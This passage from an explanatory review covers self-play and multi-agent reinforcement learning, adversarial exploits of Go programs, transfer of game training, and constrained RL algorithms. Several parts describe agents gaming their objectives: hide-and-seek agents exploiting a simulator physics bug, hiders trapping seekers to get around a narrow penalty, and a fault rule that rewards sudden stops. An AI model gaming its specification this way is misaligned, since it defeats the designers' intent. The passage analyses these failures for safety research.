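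Researchers have ruled out the Go program's convolutional design as the sole cause, and they consider self-play a likely one. If both players wrongly evaluate a ring of stones as safe, neither attacks it, so training never exposes the mistake. Nobody has confirmed this by training an equally strong Go program without self-play.

In other tests, more varied training has helped somewhat but has not eliminated weaknesses. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a two-player game to compare several training methods, including league training and policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a general form of double oracle. Policies from the two-player methods were mostly harder to exploit than one trained for a single player, but a PPO attacker trained against any one of them eventually won more than half its games. AlphaStar's exploiters similarly improved its league without finding every weakness.

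Methods that find failures with less computing would help, because the attacks used most of the computing in the nine-round defence. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents one such method, MADRID, which finds a policy's failures by searching through game settings rather than by training an opponent.

This kind of weakness differs from a general lack of strength, as a human victory in July 2026 shows. *Humans strike back* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 after months of studying it, with a two-stone handicap in his favour. Some analysts had thought a human might need six stones, so the result suggests they had overestimated KataGo's lead. But Shin played a calm territorial game in the decider and said he could not be confident of winning consistently even with two stones, whereas Pelrine had won while giving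 away nine.

### Partners with other habits

Self-play agents can fail with partners who share their goals as well as against trained attackers.

In cooperative games, a Nash equilibrium strategy can fail with an unfamiliar partner. For example, two people who meet in a corridor pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, but they collide if one keeps left and the other keeps right. Agents trained by self-play settle on one convention and never practise the other.

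Overcooked is a video game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen and earn points by serving soup. Carroll and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version and trained agents by self-play and by population-based training, which uses a group of learning agents. The agents did very well when paired with themselves. When paired with a simple model that imitated human players, they did significantly worse than agents trained to work with that model. A study with real people found the same pattern, though less strongly. The agents trained with the human model gained mainly by adapting to their partner's actions, whereas self-play agents act as if their partner were a copy of themselves.

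Other-Play tries to stop agents from relying on arbitrary habits. Suppose two players who can't communicate must each choose one of ten levers. They score only if they choose the same one: nine of the levers then pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Ordinary self-play settles on one of the nine, since that earns the full point in training. But nothing distinguishes the nine, so two agents from separate training runs will match only about one time in nine and average 0.11 points. Other-Play randomly relabels the partner's version of the game during training:

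$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[J(\pi,\phi(\pi))\big]$$

Here J(π, π′) is the score two partners get when they play policies π and π′, and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged. Under this objective, choosing any one of the nine levers scores 0.11 on average and choosing the tenth scores 0.9, so both agents choose the tenth.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) applied the idea to the cooperative card game Hanabi, where the resulting agents could play with unfamiliar programs and with people. Designers had to specify the interchangeable parts of the game in advance, which is much easier for coloured cards than for a city street. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) found that several incompatible policies can all maximise the Other-Play objective, so two agents may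 choose different ones. A tie-breaking rule solves the formal problem, but Treutlein and colleagues point out that arbitrary tie-breaking is what the research was trying to avoid.

Another remedy is to train with many kinds of partner. Fictitious Co-Play builds a pool of self-play agents, then trains one agent to work with all of them. But every partner in the pool has learned to maximise the same reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen where onion soup is more efficient than tomato soup. The whole pool makes onion soup, so when a human prefers to cook tomatoes, the trained agent spoils the human's plan.

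CoMeDi, the method in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), creates more variety by finding conventions that work well among their own users but badly with one another, then trains the final agent with this mixture. In one Overcooked kitchen, people scored higher with this agent than with an expert human partner, although the statistical evidence was weak (p = 0.045). *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies the kitchens as well as the partners. In a study with 73 people in two kitchens, its agent coordinated better with participants than agents from five earlier methods did, including Fictitious Co-Play and CoMeDi.

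This is progress, but the studies measure points earned for delivering soup. An agent could raise its average score by working well with most people and still get in the way of a few.

### What an average leaves out

Suppose opponents or partners of type i make up a share p_i of encounters, and the policy breaks its constraint in a fraction v_i of encounters with that type. The overall rate of violations is

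$$V=\sum_i p_i v_i$$

A test can estimate V only for the mixture of types in the test. A policy might break the constraint in half its encounters with one unusual type and never otherwise. If that type makes up one test encounter in 10,000, the policy breaks the constraint once in 20,000 encounters. If the type later makes up one encounter in 50, the same policy breaks it once in 100.

More testing does not remove the risk of failure against unfamiliar opponents, because the results apply only to opponents drawn in the same way as those in the test. For example, after 3,000 independent test games without a violation, we can be 95% confident that the true violation rate against such opponents is below about one in 1,000.

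A high win rate is even weaker evidence of safety, because a safety violation may not count as a loss. Even if a race disqualifies any driver who causes a collision, a 99% win rate means only that the policy causes collisions in at most 1% of races against the opponents it was tested against, and a 1% collision rate would be far too high on a public road.

One could instead require the policy to stay within its cost budget against every opponent in some set Π:

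$$\max_{\pi'\in\Pi} C(\pi,\pi')\le d$$

where C(π, π′) is the expected cost when π meets π′. Everything then depends on the choice of Π. Gleave and colleagues confined their study to zero-sum games partly because even the best policy may be exploitable in a collaborative activity such as driving. If Π includes drivers determined to cause a crash, perhaps no policy qualifies except one that stays parked. If Π includes only copies of the policy, the requirement is nearly empty.

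*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a way to find rational adversaries, whose behaviour would make sense with some other partner. In a coin-collecting game, an ordinary adversary can always reduce the score to zero by collecting nothing, which reveals little about the policy being tested. A rational adversary still cut the reward from 240 in self-play to 4.6, because the self-play agent depended on both players moving around each other clockwise. People rely on similar habits when they pass on a pavement, and someone from elsewhere may have learned to go the other way without meaning any harm.

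Even with a reasonable Π, testers can try only some of its members. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defended agents against 432 attackers that tamper with an agent's observations, each trained with different settings. The most damaging 5% of attackers for each agent overlapped little with those for the others, so a set of attackers that exposes one agent's weaknesses may miss another's. The paper measures results by conditional value at risk, the average over the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. This is more informative than an overall average, but it still covers only the attackers in the test.

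### How many enemies does a robot have?

Most people a delivery robot meets will not have used months of computing time to find ways to defeat it, so such failures may be less likely in ordinary use. KataGo's history partly supports this argument. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness before them. Training their ring attack took 14% as much computing as training KataGo, and it required unlimited access to KataGo's network. Most of the policies that Gleave and colleagues attacked also withstood unusual opponents that had not been trained to beat them. A robot working with trained staff in a closed warehouse may never meet an opponent trained to defeat it.

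Finding an attack takes a lot of resources, but using it may not. Pelrine learned the ring attack from game records alone, and other players have since used it against several programs. Every copy of a fixed policy has the same weakness, and someone can study a public system to prepare an attack on a private one. Engineers can often stop a known attack with little effort, as KataGo's developer did. But Gleave and colleagues note that developers of safety-critical systems normally test a policy and then freeze it, so each repair requires new safety tests.

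The reply also doesn't cover failures that occur without an adversary. The people in the Overcooked study were trying to help. The Honor of Kings policy lost every game against two unfamiliar heroes, even though it never faced a skilled opponent. Rare encounters also add up. If one person in 100,000 behaves in a way that makes a robot unsafe, a fleet with a million encounters a day will meet ten such people a day on average.

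The weight the reply deserves therefore depends on who interacts with the system and what they stand to gain. An automated sales assistant on a public website is more vulnerable than the warehouse robot, because any customer who finds a sentence that reliably produces a discount has a reason to reuse it and tell others.

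## What has moved from games to other tasks, the policy or the training method?

Training methods have transferred from games to other tasks better than trained policies have. A policy that breaks down against an unfamiliar opponent in its own game seems unlikely to do well on a different task. In Quartz's *Why are AI researchers so obsessed with games?* (August 2018), Julian Togelius of New York University said he had seen few things trained on a game and then transferred to the real world, but that methods invented for playing games had been applied there. One of these is Monte Carlo tree search, which researchers developed to play Go and the European Space Agency later used to plan routes for space probes.

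Attempts to reuse policies are now more common. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) report in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* that drones that learned by racing one another have flown on real hardware. Researchers have also tested whether language models reason better after training on text games. Some of the earliest tests took place entirely in simulation, where a fall does no damage.

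### A sumo wrestler in the wind

In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) used self-play to train simulated robots to wrestle. A robot earned 1,000 points for knocking its opponent down or pushing it out of the ring, and lost 1,000 for a defeat or a draw. The researchers then removed the opponent, set the network's inputs for opponent information to zero, and tested how long a trained wrestler could stay upright in wind. The wrestler had not encountered wind in training, so this was a test of zero-shot transfer.

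Each run lasted up to 500 steps and ended early if the robot fell or left the ring. The robot had 50 steps to steady itself before the wind pushed it away from the centre in half the runs and towards the centre in the rest. For comparison, a robot that had trained alone to walk took the same test. The table gives the average number of steps each robot lasted over 200 runs.

| Wind force | Wrestler | Walker |
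|---|---|---|
| 200 | 372 | 179 |
| 300 | 327 | 139 |
| 400 | 247 | 116 |
| 500 | 181 | 103 |
| 600 | 123 | 95 |

The wrestler lasted about twice as long as the walker in the weakest wind and about 30% longer in the strongest. Even in the strongest wind, the walker lasted an average of 45 steps beyond its steadying time. This average doesn't support the claim in OpenAI's blog post on the project, *Competitive Self Play*, that robots trained to walk would fall over immediately.

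Competition may not fully explain the result. The walker had learned to move forwards, so it may have left the ring even without wind. The wrestler had also been rewarded directly for staying upright near the centre of the ring during the first 10–15% of training, and the designers gradually replaced this reward with the one for winning. A robot trained alone to stay in place against random pushes would have been a better comparison.

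Falling was the main failure in the wind test, and it also lost matches in sumo, so the test measured only a limit that the robots had already learned from the game's reward. It did not show, for example, whether the wrestlers that learned to knock opponents over with their heads would do the same to a bystander.

The test also could not expose weaknesses against opponents, because a policy can cope with a new physical force and still fail against another robot's unfamiliar behaviour. The wrestlers that Gleave and colleagues attacked came from this project, including the one that kept falling over against a kneeling attacker.

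### Retraining hide-and-seek players

Fine-tuning, which means training an already trained network further, is an easier test because the policy can adapt. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned agents that had learned hide-and-seek by self-play. One to three hiders faced one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, boxes and ramps. Agents could move the boxes and ramps or lock them in place. At each step, the hiders earned 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 point otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers could not move and nobody scored, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

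The hide-and-seek agents learned to use boxes and ramps without being rewarded specifically for doing so. After about 25 million games, the hiders were locking boxes together to make shelters. The seekers learned to climb in by ramp after another 75 million games, and after 10 million more, the hiders learned to drag the ramps away and lock them before the seekers could move.

Baker and colleagues then fine-tuned the agents on five single-agent tests and compared them with networks that had no earlier training and with networks trained, without opponents, on a reward for reaching rarely visited situations. In four of the tests, they reset the network's final layer and trained the whole network. In the fifth, a counting test, they froze the policy and trained only a new output that took the policy's memory as input.

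| Test | Task | Result of hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes disappear to the left or right, then predict how many went each way | Slightly worse than training to explore |
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both baselines |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order the agent has to discover | Slightly better than both baselines |
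| Construction from a blueprint | Put a box on each of one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both baselines |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as no earlier training, but slightly slower to learn |

The last result is the most surprising, because hiders build shelters in nearly every game. Baker and colleagues conjecture that the network's skills are entangled, so further training cannot easily separate the ability to build from everything else the network does during a game. On this account, the three gains came from reusing the network's way of representing a scene. The conjecture is consistent with another of their experiments, in which they fine-tuned copies of the policy from different stages of training. On the two construction tests, a copy from before the agents used any tools did about as well as the later ones.

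Longer training in the game helped on the lock and return task, where the final copy of the policy scored 20% better than the earliest. On the counting task, however, the earliest copy did much better than all the baselines, and later copies lost the ability. The strongest player may therefore not be the best starting point for another task, so a team that wants to reuse a competitive policy would have to test copies from several stages of training.

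All of this evidence concerns speed of learning and final score. None of the tests set a limit the agent had to respect, although two subtracted 5 points for unlocking a box.

### Exploiting the simulator

The hide-and-seek agents also found flaws in the simulated physics. The simulation let agents push themselves along even when they were not touching the ground. After 380 million games, seekers were using this to "surf" on boxes. They dragged a box to a locked ramp, climbed from the ramp onto the box, held on and pushed, and the box carried them to the hiders' shelter. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built their shelter.

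Competition encouraged the seekers to exploit an error in the simulator that let them stand on a box and push themselves along, because this won them games. A robot that tried this on a real floor would go nowhere. Through the same competition, the hiders then learned a defence against something that cannot happen outside the simulator.

Some hiders learned to run away from the play area, shielding themselves with boxes. A 10-point penalty for straying too far discourages this, but a hider scores 2 points more per step when hidden than when seen, so five steps of hiding would offset one penalty.

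A variant of the game shows how agents respond to a narrowly written penalty. The hiders had to protect 50 pieces of food. They lost 3 points for each piece the seekers collected, and 1 point whenever they were too close to the outer wall after the preparation phase. The hiders used the preparation phase to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. Baker and colleagues had expected them to build a large fort around the food.

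When the designers applied the wall penalty during preparation as well, the hiders stayed near the middle and pushed the seekers into the corner with a long box, trapping them there. This took about 140 billion steps of experience to learn, instead of 70 billion. The penalty changed where the hiders stood, but no rule covered what they did to the seekers. A warehouse robot penalised only for touching people might similarly learn to clear its path by pushing a trolley into them.

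### Game skills under human control

If the difficulty is that one network mixes all its skills together, a designer can try to keep them apart from the beginning. Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Guided Skill Discovery Through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, did this in a study from September 2026. Their simulated robots learned one-on-one games, including sumo for four-legged robots and boxing for humanoids. Each agent consisted of two networks that trained together:

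1. An upper network observed the whole game and, every ten steps, chose one of five or six numbered skills.
2. A lower network turned the chosen skill into joint movements. It observed only the robot's own body, so that a skill would not depend on what the opponent was doing.
3. The lower network earned a bonus, on top of the game's reward, when a third network could tell from the robot's body which skill was in use. This kept the skills distinct.

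After training, a person with a keyboard replaced the upper network. Five people, including two of the study's authors, practised for up to five minutes and then steered the robots through tasks that were not part of the games. They drove the sumo robot through a maze and used it to push a cube, and they walked the boxing robot through another maze. Each person attempted each task five times, and the average success rate was at least 84% on every task. The lower network had no further training, and the tests ran in a different physics simulator from training.

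This is stronger evidence for reusable skills than the hide-and-seek tests provide, because it requires no fine-tuning. However, the study was small and used no real robots, and Rho and colleagues did not ask people to attempt the same tasks with skills learned another way. The results therefore don't establish that training in a game produces better skills for mazes or cubes than other methods do.

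The main limit that Rho and colleagues identify is that agents learn only the skills a game requires. A boxing robot, for instance, is unlikely to learn to handle small objects. The same reasoning applies to restraint. In the boxing game, the robot earns points for damage to its opponent, which grows with the square of the glove's speed at impact, so it has no reason to learn a gentle touch.

In the maze and cube tasks, the human made all the larger decisions. These tasks no longer used the upper network, which decided when to attack and when to retreat and is the part that competition might have made reckless. Any caution in the mazes came from the people, and the study recorded only success and time, not collisions with the walls.

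Even with a human in charge, the skills can be unpredictable, because one skill followed by another can produce a movement that neither produces alone. In the boxing robot, one such pair produces a powerful forward punch. Six skills form 30 ordered pairs, so testing each skill separately for safety would miss much of what an operator can trigger by accident.

### From Dota 2 to a robot hand

OpenAI's robotics team made the best-known transfer of a training method. Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, trained a policy for a five-fingered robot hand that had to turn a block to a target orientation, then to another, until it dropped the block. They used the system that trained OpenAI Five, a distributed version of PPO called Rapid, without any modifications. For the hand, it worked like this:

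1. A pool of 384 machines downloaded the latest policy and ran it in simulations of the hand, each with its own friction, masses and other physical properties.
2. The machines sent the resulting experience to a central computer, which used PPO to update the policy.
3. The machines downloaded the new version and started again. Together they generated about two years of simulated experience per hour.

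This training loop does not depend on what is being simulated, so the team could reuse it for the robot hand with a new simulator, observations, reward and network. OpenAI's *Learning dexterity* (2018) states that the hand's policy learned from scratch, so no knowledge of Dota 2 came with the software. Quartz notes that the Dota 2 agent could not have controlled a hand.

OpenAI built and tested a powerful learning system for Dota 2, and its robotics team then used that system to train a robot hand. Jonas Schneider, a member of the team, told Quartz that within a couple of weeks the Dota code matched what they had been trying to build for months. But the hand's training was ordinary single-agent training, with no opponent and no self-play. The case is therefore weak evidence that competition itself is useful elsewhere.

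Some roboticists also doubted how general the system was. OpenAI later trained the hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube. In MIT Technology Review's *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik’s Cube*, the roboticist Dmitry Berenson argued that the projects shared components but that each new task took a huge amount of engineering. *DeXtreme* (2022) describes a similar skill learned with far less computing power than OpenAI used and a hand that cost about a tenth as much.

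The policy earned 5 points for reaching a target, plus a smaller reward for turning the block the right way. It lost 20 points for dropping the block, which also ended the run. The penalty sets no limit on how often the block may fall, so a team that reuses Rapid for a task with a safety constraint still has to add the constraint.

### Beating one's own record under a limit

Video compression is the clearest case of a method from games being used under an explicit limit. *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression* (Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues, 2022) used MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns a model of how its actions change the situation and uses that model to search for good moves. Instead of game moves, the agent chose how strongly to compress each frame of a video. Light compression preserves quality but uses more bits. The agent had to maximize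 quality without exceeding a target bitrate, the number of bits per second.

A penalty for exceeding the target would need a different weight for each video and each target, because a football match is much harder to compress than a person talking in front of a still background. Mandhane and colleagues instead gave the agent a win or a loss depending on how it did against its own past results. For every combination of video and target, the training program kept a running average of the quality and of the overshoot, which is the bitrate minus the target. Let P and O be the quality and overshoot of a new attempt, and let P̄ and Ō be the past averages. The return is then

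$$R=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if } O\le 0,\ \bar O\le 0 \text{ and } P\ge\bar P\\ +1 & \text{if } (O>0 \text{ or } \bar O>0) \text{ and } O\le\bar O\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Quality counts only if both the new attempt and the past average are within the limit. If either is over, the smaller overshoot wins. Here are some invented results for a target of 500 kilobits per second (kbps), with quality in decibels (dB):

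| Past average | New attempt | Return | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 490 kbps, 38 dB | 495 kbps, 39 dB | +1 | Both are within the limit and quality is higher |
| 490 kbps, 38 dB | 480 kbps, 37 dB | −1 | Both are within the limit and quality is lower |
| 490 kbps, 38 dB | 501 kbps, 42 dB | −1 | The new attempt breaks the limit |
| 520 kbps, 40 dB | 510 kbps, 36 dB | +1 | Both break the limit, the new attempt by less |
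| 520 kbps, 40 dB | 495 kbps, 35 dB | +1 | The new attempt is within the limit |

In the third row, the agent loses despite a large gain in quality because it exceeds the limit by one kilobit per second. With an ordinary penalty, a big enough improvement would have outweighed the excess. In the fourth row, the agent wins with an attempt that still breaks the limit, which is a concern for anyone who wants a hard constraint.

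The agent can also trade quality against risk when it isn't sure how many bits a choice will use. Suppose its past results are within the limit, and one style of compression beats them 80% of the time but exceeds the limit the other 20%. That style's average return is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A more cautious style never exceeds the limit but beats the past quality only 60% of the time, so its average return is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Training therefore favours the riskier style. The limit takes priority within each comparison, but the agent maximises its average return over many comparisons, which doesn't cap how often it exceeds the limit.

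Mandhane and colleagues tested the trained agent on 3,062 five-second clips, each at nine targets. They compared it with libvpx, a widely used video compression program, and with a version of MuZero with a penalty whose weight was adjusted during training.

| Method | Over the target | Over by more than 5% | Within 5% of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| libvpx | 64.0% | 6.1% | 71.3% |
| MuZero, competing with its past results | 20.3% | 2.0% | 84.1% |
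| MuZero, adjusted penalty | 25.8% | 25.5% | 0.7% |

The agent that competed with its past results also needed 4.7% fewer bits than libvpx for the same quality, and a variant with a small bonus for saving bits needed 6.3% fewer. It is therefore the only case here that improved on standard software in both quality and compliance. The adjusted penalty did badly in both respects, usually leaving much of the allowance unused yet exceeding the target by more than 5% in a quarter of cases. Mandhane and colleagues had to tune the penalty repeatedly to get a stable result, so better tuning might have improved it somewhat.

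As with the robot hand, only the training method came from games. The agent learned from 20,000 videos and reused no network from Go or chess. Mandhane and colleagues also distinguish their approach from self-play, because their agent worked alone and competed only with a record of its earlier scores. It had no opponent that could develop a new strategy, so it did not face the problem of unfamiliar opponents.

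The video-encoding agent still broke its limit in about a fifth of the tests. That may be fine for video, where a small excess is acceptable in practice, but it would rule out a robot that had to avoid people. Breaking the limit in training did no harm, and the program could measure every overshoot exactly. The method also has to encode each video several times at each target before its past average is a useful standard. Traffic never repeats exactly, so a driving agent could compete with its own record in this way only in a simulator that replays the same scenes.

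## How can constraints be imposed during competitive training?

The video-compression agent's definition of a win included its limit. Most other methods record violations as a separate signal, called a cost, and use it to guide training. Researchers designed these methods mainly for a single agent in an unchanging environment. In a competition the opponents can change, so a method that works as intended can still produce a policy that is safe only against its training opponents.

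### Penalties, early endings and budgets

The simplest method is a penalty with a fixed weight λ. It needs no new algorithm, because a self-play program can treat r − λc like any other reward. *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* (Du, Gou and Cai, 2025) reports that most work on multi-agent learning handles safety this way, even though a penalty does not guarantee that the constraint holds.

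Another option is to end the episode at the first violation. The agent then loses whatever it would have earned afterwards, so this works like a penalty equal to the expected return from that point on. A delivery robot that earns 1 point per step, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, gives up about 100 points if a collision ends the episode with very many steps left, but at most 5 if only five steps were left. An agent that expects to lose points for the rest of the episode gains by crashing. Designers of competitive games can prevent this by counting a violation as a defeat, but a player who is almost certain to lose anyway still has little reason to be careful. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, also point out that early termination does not actively keep the policy from reaching a violation.

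With both methods, the designer has to guess how strong the deterrent should be. The Lagrangian method adjusts λ during training instead. After each policy update, the program estimates the expected cost C(π) from recent episodes and applies the rule

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\beta\,(C(\pi)-d)\big)$$

where d is the cost budget and β sets the size of the change. If the budget is 0.02 collisions per race, the policy averages 0.05 and β is 10, each round adds 0.3 to λ.

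Kushwaha and colleagues describe λ as the price of violating the constraint. Under mild conditions, the right value of λ leads to the best policy within the budget. That policy uses its whole budget if λ settles above zero, and would have met the budget without the constraint if λ settles at zero. Before λ settles, however, the agent can exceed the budget because λ is still too low, or learn slowly because λ started too high. In *GUARD*, a benchmark of safe learning algorithms, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) note that a widely used Lagrangian algorithm has no theoretical guarantee of meeting its constraint.

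Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, tries to keep every update close to the budget. From the current policy π_k, it looks for a new policy π that solves

$$\text{maximise }\;\mathbb{E}\big[A(s,a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_C(s,a)\big]\le d\quad\text{and}\quad D(\pi,\pi_k)\le\delta$$

A(s,a) is the advantage of action a in state s, the extra return it should bring compared with what π_k usually does there. A_C is the same quantity for cost. The averages are over the states that π_k visited and the actions that π would take in them. D is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two policies' action probabilities differ, and δ keeps the new policy close to the old one. The program shortens any calculated step that would break the constraint.

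The prediction can still be wrong, because the new policy will visit somewhat different states. Kushwaha and colleagues give the worst case:

$$C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here ε is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 1,400ε. Even an ε of 0.001 would allow an excess of 1.4, which is 70 times a budget of 0.02. Real updates may overshoot far less, but the guarantee alone is weak in long tasks.

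### Whose collision is it?

A constrained Markov game is a Markov game in which each agent also has costs and budgets. With one cost per agent, agent i's constraint is

$$C_i(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c_i(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d_i$$

where a_t contains the actions of all n agents. Every agent's policy affects the expected cost, so one agent can go over budget without changing its own behaviour at all. Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, give the example of two cars that both decide to cross an unprotected junction, neither aware of the other. Each decision would be safe by itself.

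The designer has to decide which events count towards each agent's budget. Gu and colleagues let an agent's immediate cost depend only on the current state and its own action, but other agents still affect its later costs by changing the state. For instance, a car that runs a red light may disrupt traffic and endanger pedestrians shortly afterwards, when other cars will incur the cost.

If a collision counts against everyone involved, both drivers have a reason to avoid it. But a car hit from behind while waiting at a red light also uses up part of its budget, even though driving differently would not have helped. Kushwaha and colleagues suggest counting against each agent the amount by which it increased the overall risk. This requires estimating what would have happened had the agent acted differently, and they regard a general solution as an open problem.

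Competitive games often need a clear winner and loser, and a constraint can be imposed by making its violation a loss. Wu and colleagues use a touchdown game in which two four-legged robots each try to reach the other's end of a small field. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or is at fault in a collision. The robot moving faster towards its opponent when they collide is at fault. Because every violation has exactly one loser, the game remains zero-sum and exploitability keeps its usual meaning.

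A rule that makes the robot at fault for a collision lose can also reward bad conduct. A robot that suddenly stops in front of a running opponent wins if the opponent can't stop in time. Self-play would reinforce this tactic, and the robot's record would show no violations, so a robot with few at-fault collisions may still have many collisions overall.

Competition also changes what counts as a solution. In a constrained Nash equilibrium, no agent can raise its reward by switching to another policy that meets its own constraints while the other agents' policies stay fixed. Kushwaha and colleagues say that algorithms for finding such equilibria are not well developed. They add that an agent may have to give up a great deal of reward to stay safe if others act recklessly.

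*Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that, in a two-player zero-sum game, the total constraint violation over T episodes grows no faster than in proportion to √T. The bound on the average violation per episode therefore falls tenfold between 100 episodes and 10,000, although the total may keep growing. The proof requires independent state transitions, meaning that neither player's actions affect how the other's state changes. The result therefore doesn't cover blocking and pushing, which cause many of the accidents in a race.

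### MACPO, a constrained algorithm for teams

Algorithms for cooperative teams are further along. Gu and colleagues extended CPO to several agents under the name Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation (MACPO). All the agents share one reward, but each has its own costs and budgets. In its ideal form, a round of training goes as follows:

1. The agents act with their current policies, and the program estimates the reward and cost advantages of their actions.
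2. The program puts the agents in a random order.
3. It calculates how far the first agent may change its policy without pushing any other agent over budget.
4. Within that range, the first agent picks the policy that most improves the team's predicted reward while keeping its own predicted cost, plus a margin for error, within budget.
5. Each later agent does the same. It takes the earlier agents' new policies into account and leaves extra room in its budget for the errors that their changes may cause.

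Gu and colleagues prove that the team's reward never falls from one round to the next and that every agent always stays within its safety limits. The proof requires a safe starting policy. According to Du and colleagues, it also assumes access to the true value of every state, whereas in practice the program has to estimate those values.

The practical version makes several approximations, so it may produce a policy that exceeds the budget. If it does, the next step reduces cost without regard to reward. This recovery step handles one constraint per agent, but Du and colleagues extend it to several by giving the most weight to the constraints the agent violates by the largest amounts.

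The inequality behind steps 3 to 5 explains what happens when an agent meets strangers. If the agents change their policies from π to π̄, agent i's cost satisfies

$$C_i(\bar\pi)\le C_i(\pi)+L_i(\bar\pi_i)+\nu_i\sum_{h=1}^{n}D_{\max}(\pi_h,\bar\pi_h)$$

L_i is the predicted effect of agent i's own change, ν_i is a constant, and D_max is the largest KL divergence in any state. The sum is over all agents. In a team, the training program controls every policy and can keep all the changes small.

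A rival from another developer is not controlled in this way. Mathematically, replacing a training opponent with this rival is a very large policy change. If the rival never takes an action that the training opponent sometimes took in the same state, such as giving way, D_max is infinite and the inequality places no limit on agent i's cost, even if agent i has not changed.

Gu and colleagues also propose MAPPO-Lagrangian, which keeps MACPO's agent-by-agent updates but replaces the constrained search with PPO and a penalty weight for each cost. They compared MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian with three unconstrained algorithms, using five random seeds per task. Both quickly reduced costs to zero or almost zero, even from unsafe starting policies, while the unconstrained algorithms largely violated the limits. MACPO reduced costs more steadily, but MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more reward. HAPPO,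 one of the unconstrained algorithms, earned at least as much reward as either constrained algorithm on every task.

More recent results show a clearer advantage for the simpler method. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) tested both methods on a simulated hand-manipulation task with six agents. MAPPO-Lagrangian earned an average reward of 618.7 with no safety cost. MACPO earned 526.3 with a safety cost of 66.1, so it was less safe on this task despite its stronger theory. Zhu and colleagues also found that targeted disturbances to a few agents' observations could raise the safety costs of both algorithms without much loss of reward.

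*Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) enforces hard constraints in a low-level controller instead of using cost budgets, and a learned high-level policy coordinates the agents. It reports nearly perfect safety rates with varying numbers of agents and obstacles.

### Most benchmarks test cooperation

None of these results shows how a constrained policy performs against an opponent rewarded for making it fail, because the usual benchmarks have no such opponent. In the multi-agent model in *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), for example, each agent has its own costs, but all agents share the same reward.

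| Benchmark | Source | What the agents do | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo | Gu and colleagues | Control different body parts of one simulated robot and avoid unsafe areas | Cooperative |
| Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite | Gu and colleagues | Control different parts of robot arms that fit a peg into a hole | Cooperative |
| Safe Multi-Agent Isaac Gym | Zhu and colleagues (as users) | Manipulate objects with simulated robot hands | Cooperative |
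| Safe MPE | Du and colleagues | Move to their goals among obstacles and one another | Cooperative |
| GUARD | Zhao and colleagues | Various movement tasks, including chasing and defending | One learning agent |
| Touchdown game | Wu and colleagues | Try to reach the opponent's end of the field | Competitive |

Even tests of generalisation usually keep the other agents cooperative. Du and colleagues trained policies in small teams and used them in larger ones without further training, and they report that safety remained high. But the additional agents were trained teammates, so the test changed the number of agents but not how they behaved.

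There is less evidence from competitive training. The touchdown game directly tests all four single-agent methods, and a policy trained with a safety filter beat them. The racing drones in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also learned in competition, but without explicit safety constraints.

### An aggressive pass under a 2% budget

A policy that stays within a cost budget may exceed it when its opponents change. Suppose a designer allows a racing agent to collide in at most 2% of races. The agent can follow an aggressive policy, which dives into any gap and relies on the other car to give way, or a patient one, which waits for a clear opening. The aggressive policy could meet the limit against opponents that yield but exceed it against those that don't.

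During training, 5% of opponents refuse to yield. The aggressive policy collides with 1% of yielding opponents and 12% of the others, so its overall collision rate is

$$0.95\times1\%+0.05\times12\%=1.55\%$$

This is within budget. After deployment, 40% of opponents refuse to yield, and the rate becomes

$$0.60\times1\%+0.40\times12\%=5.4\%$$

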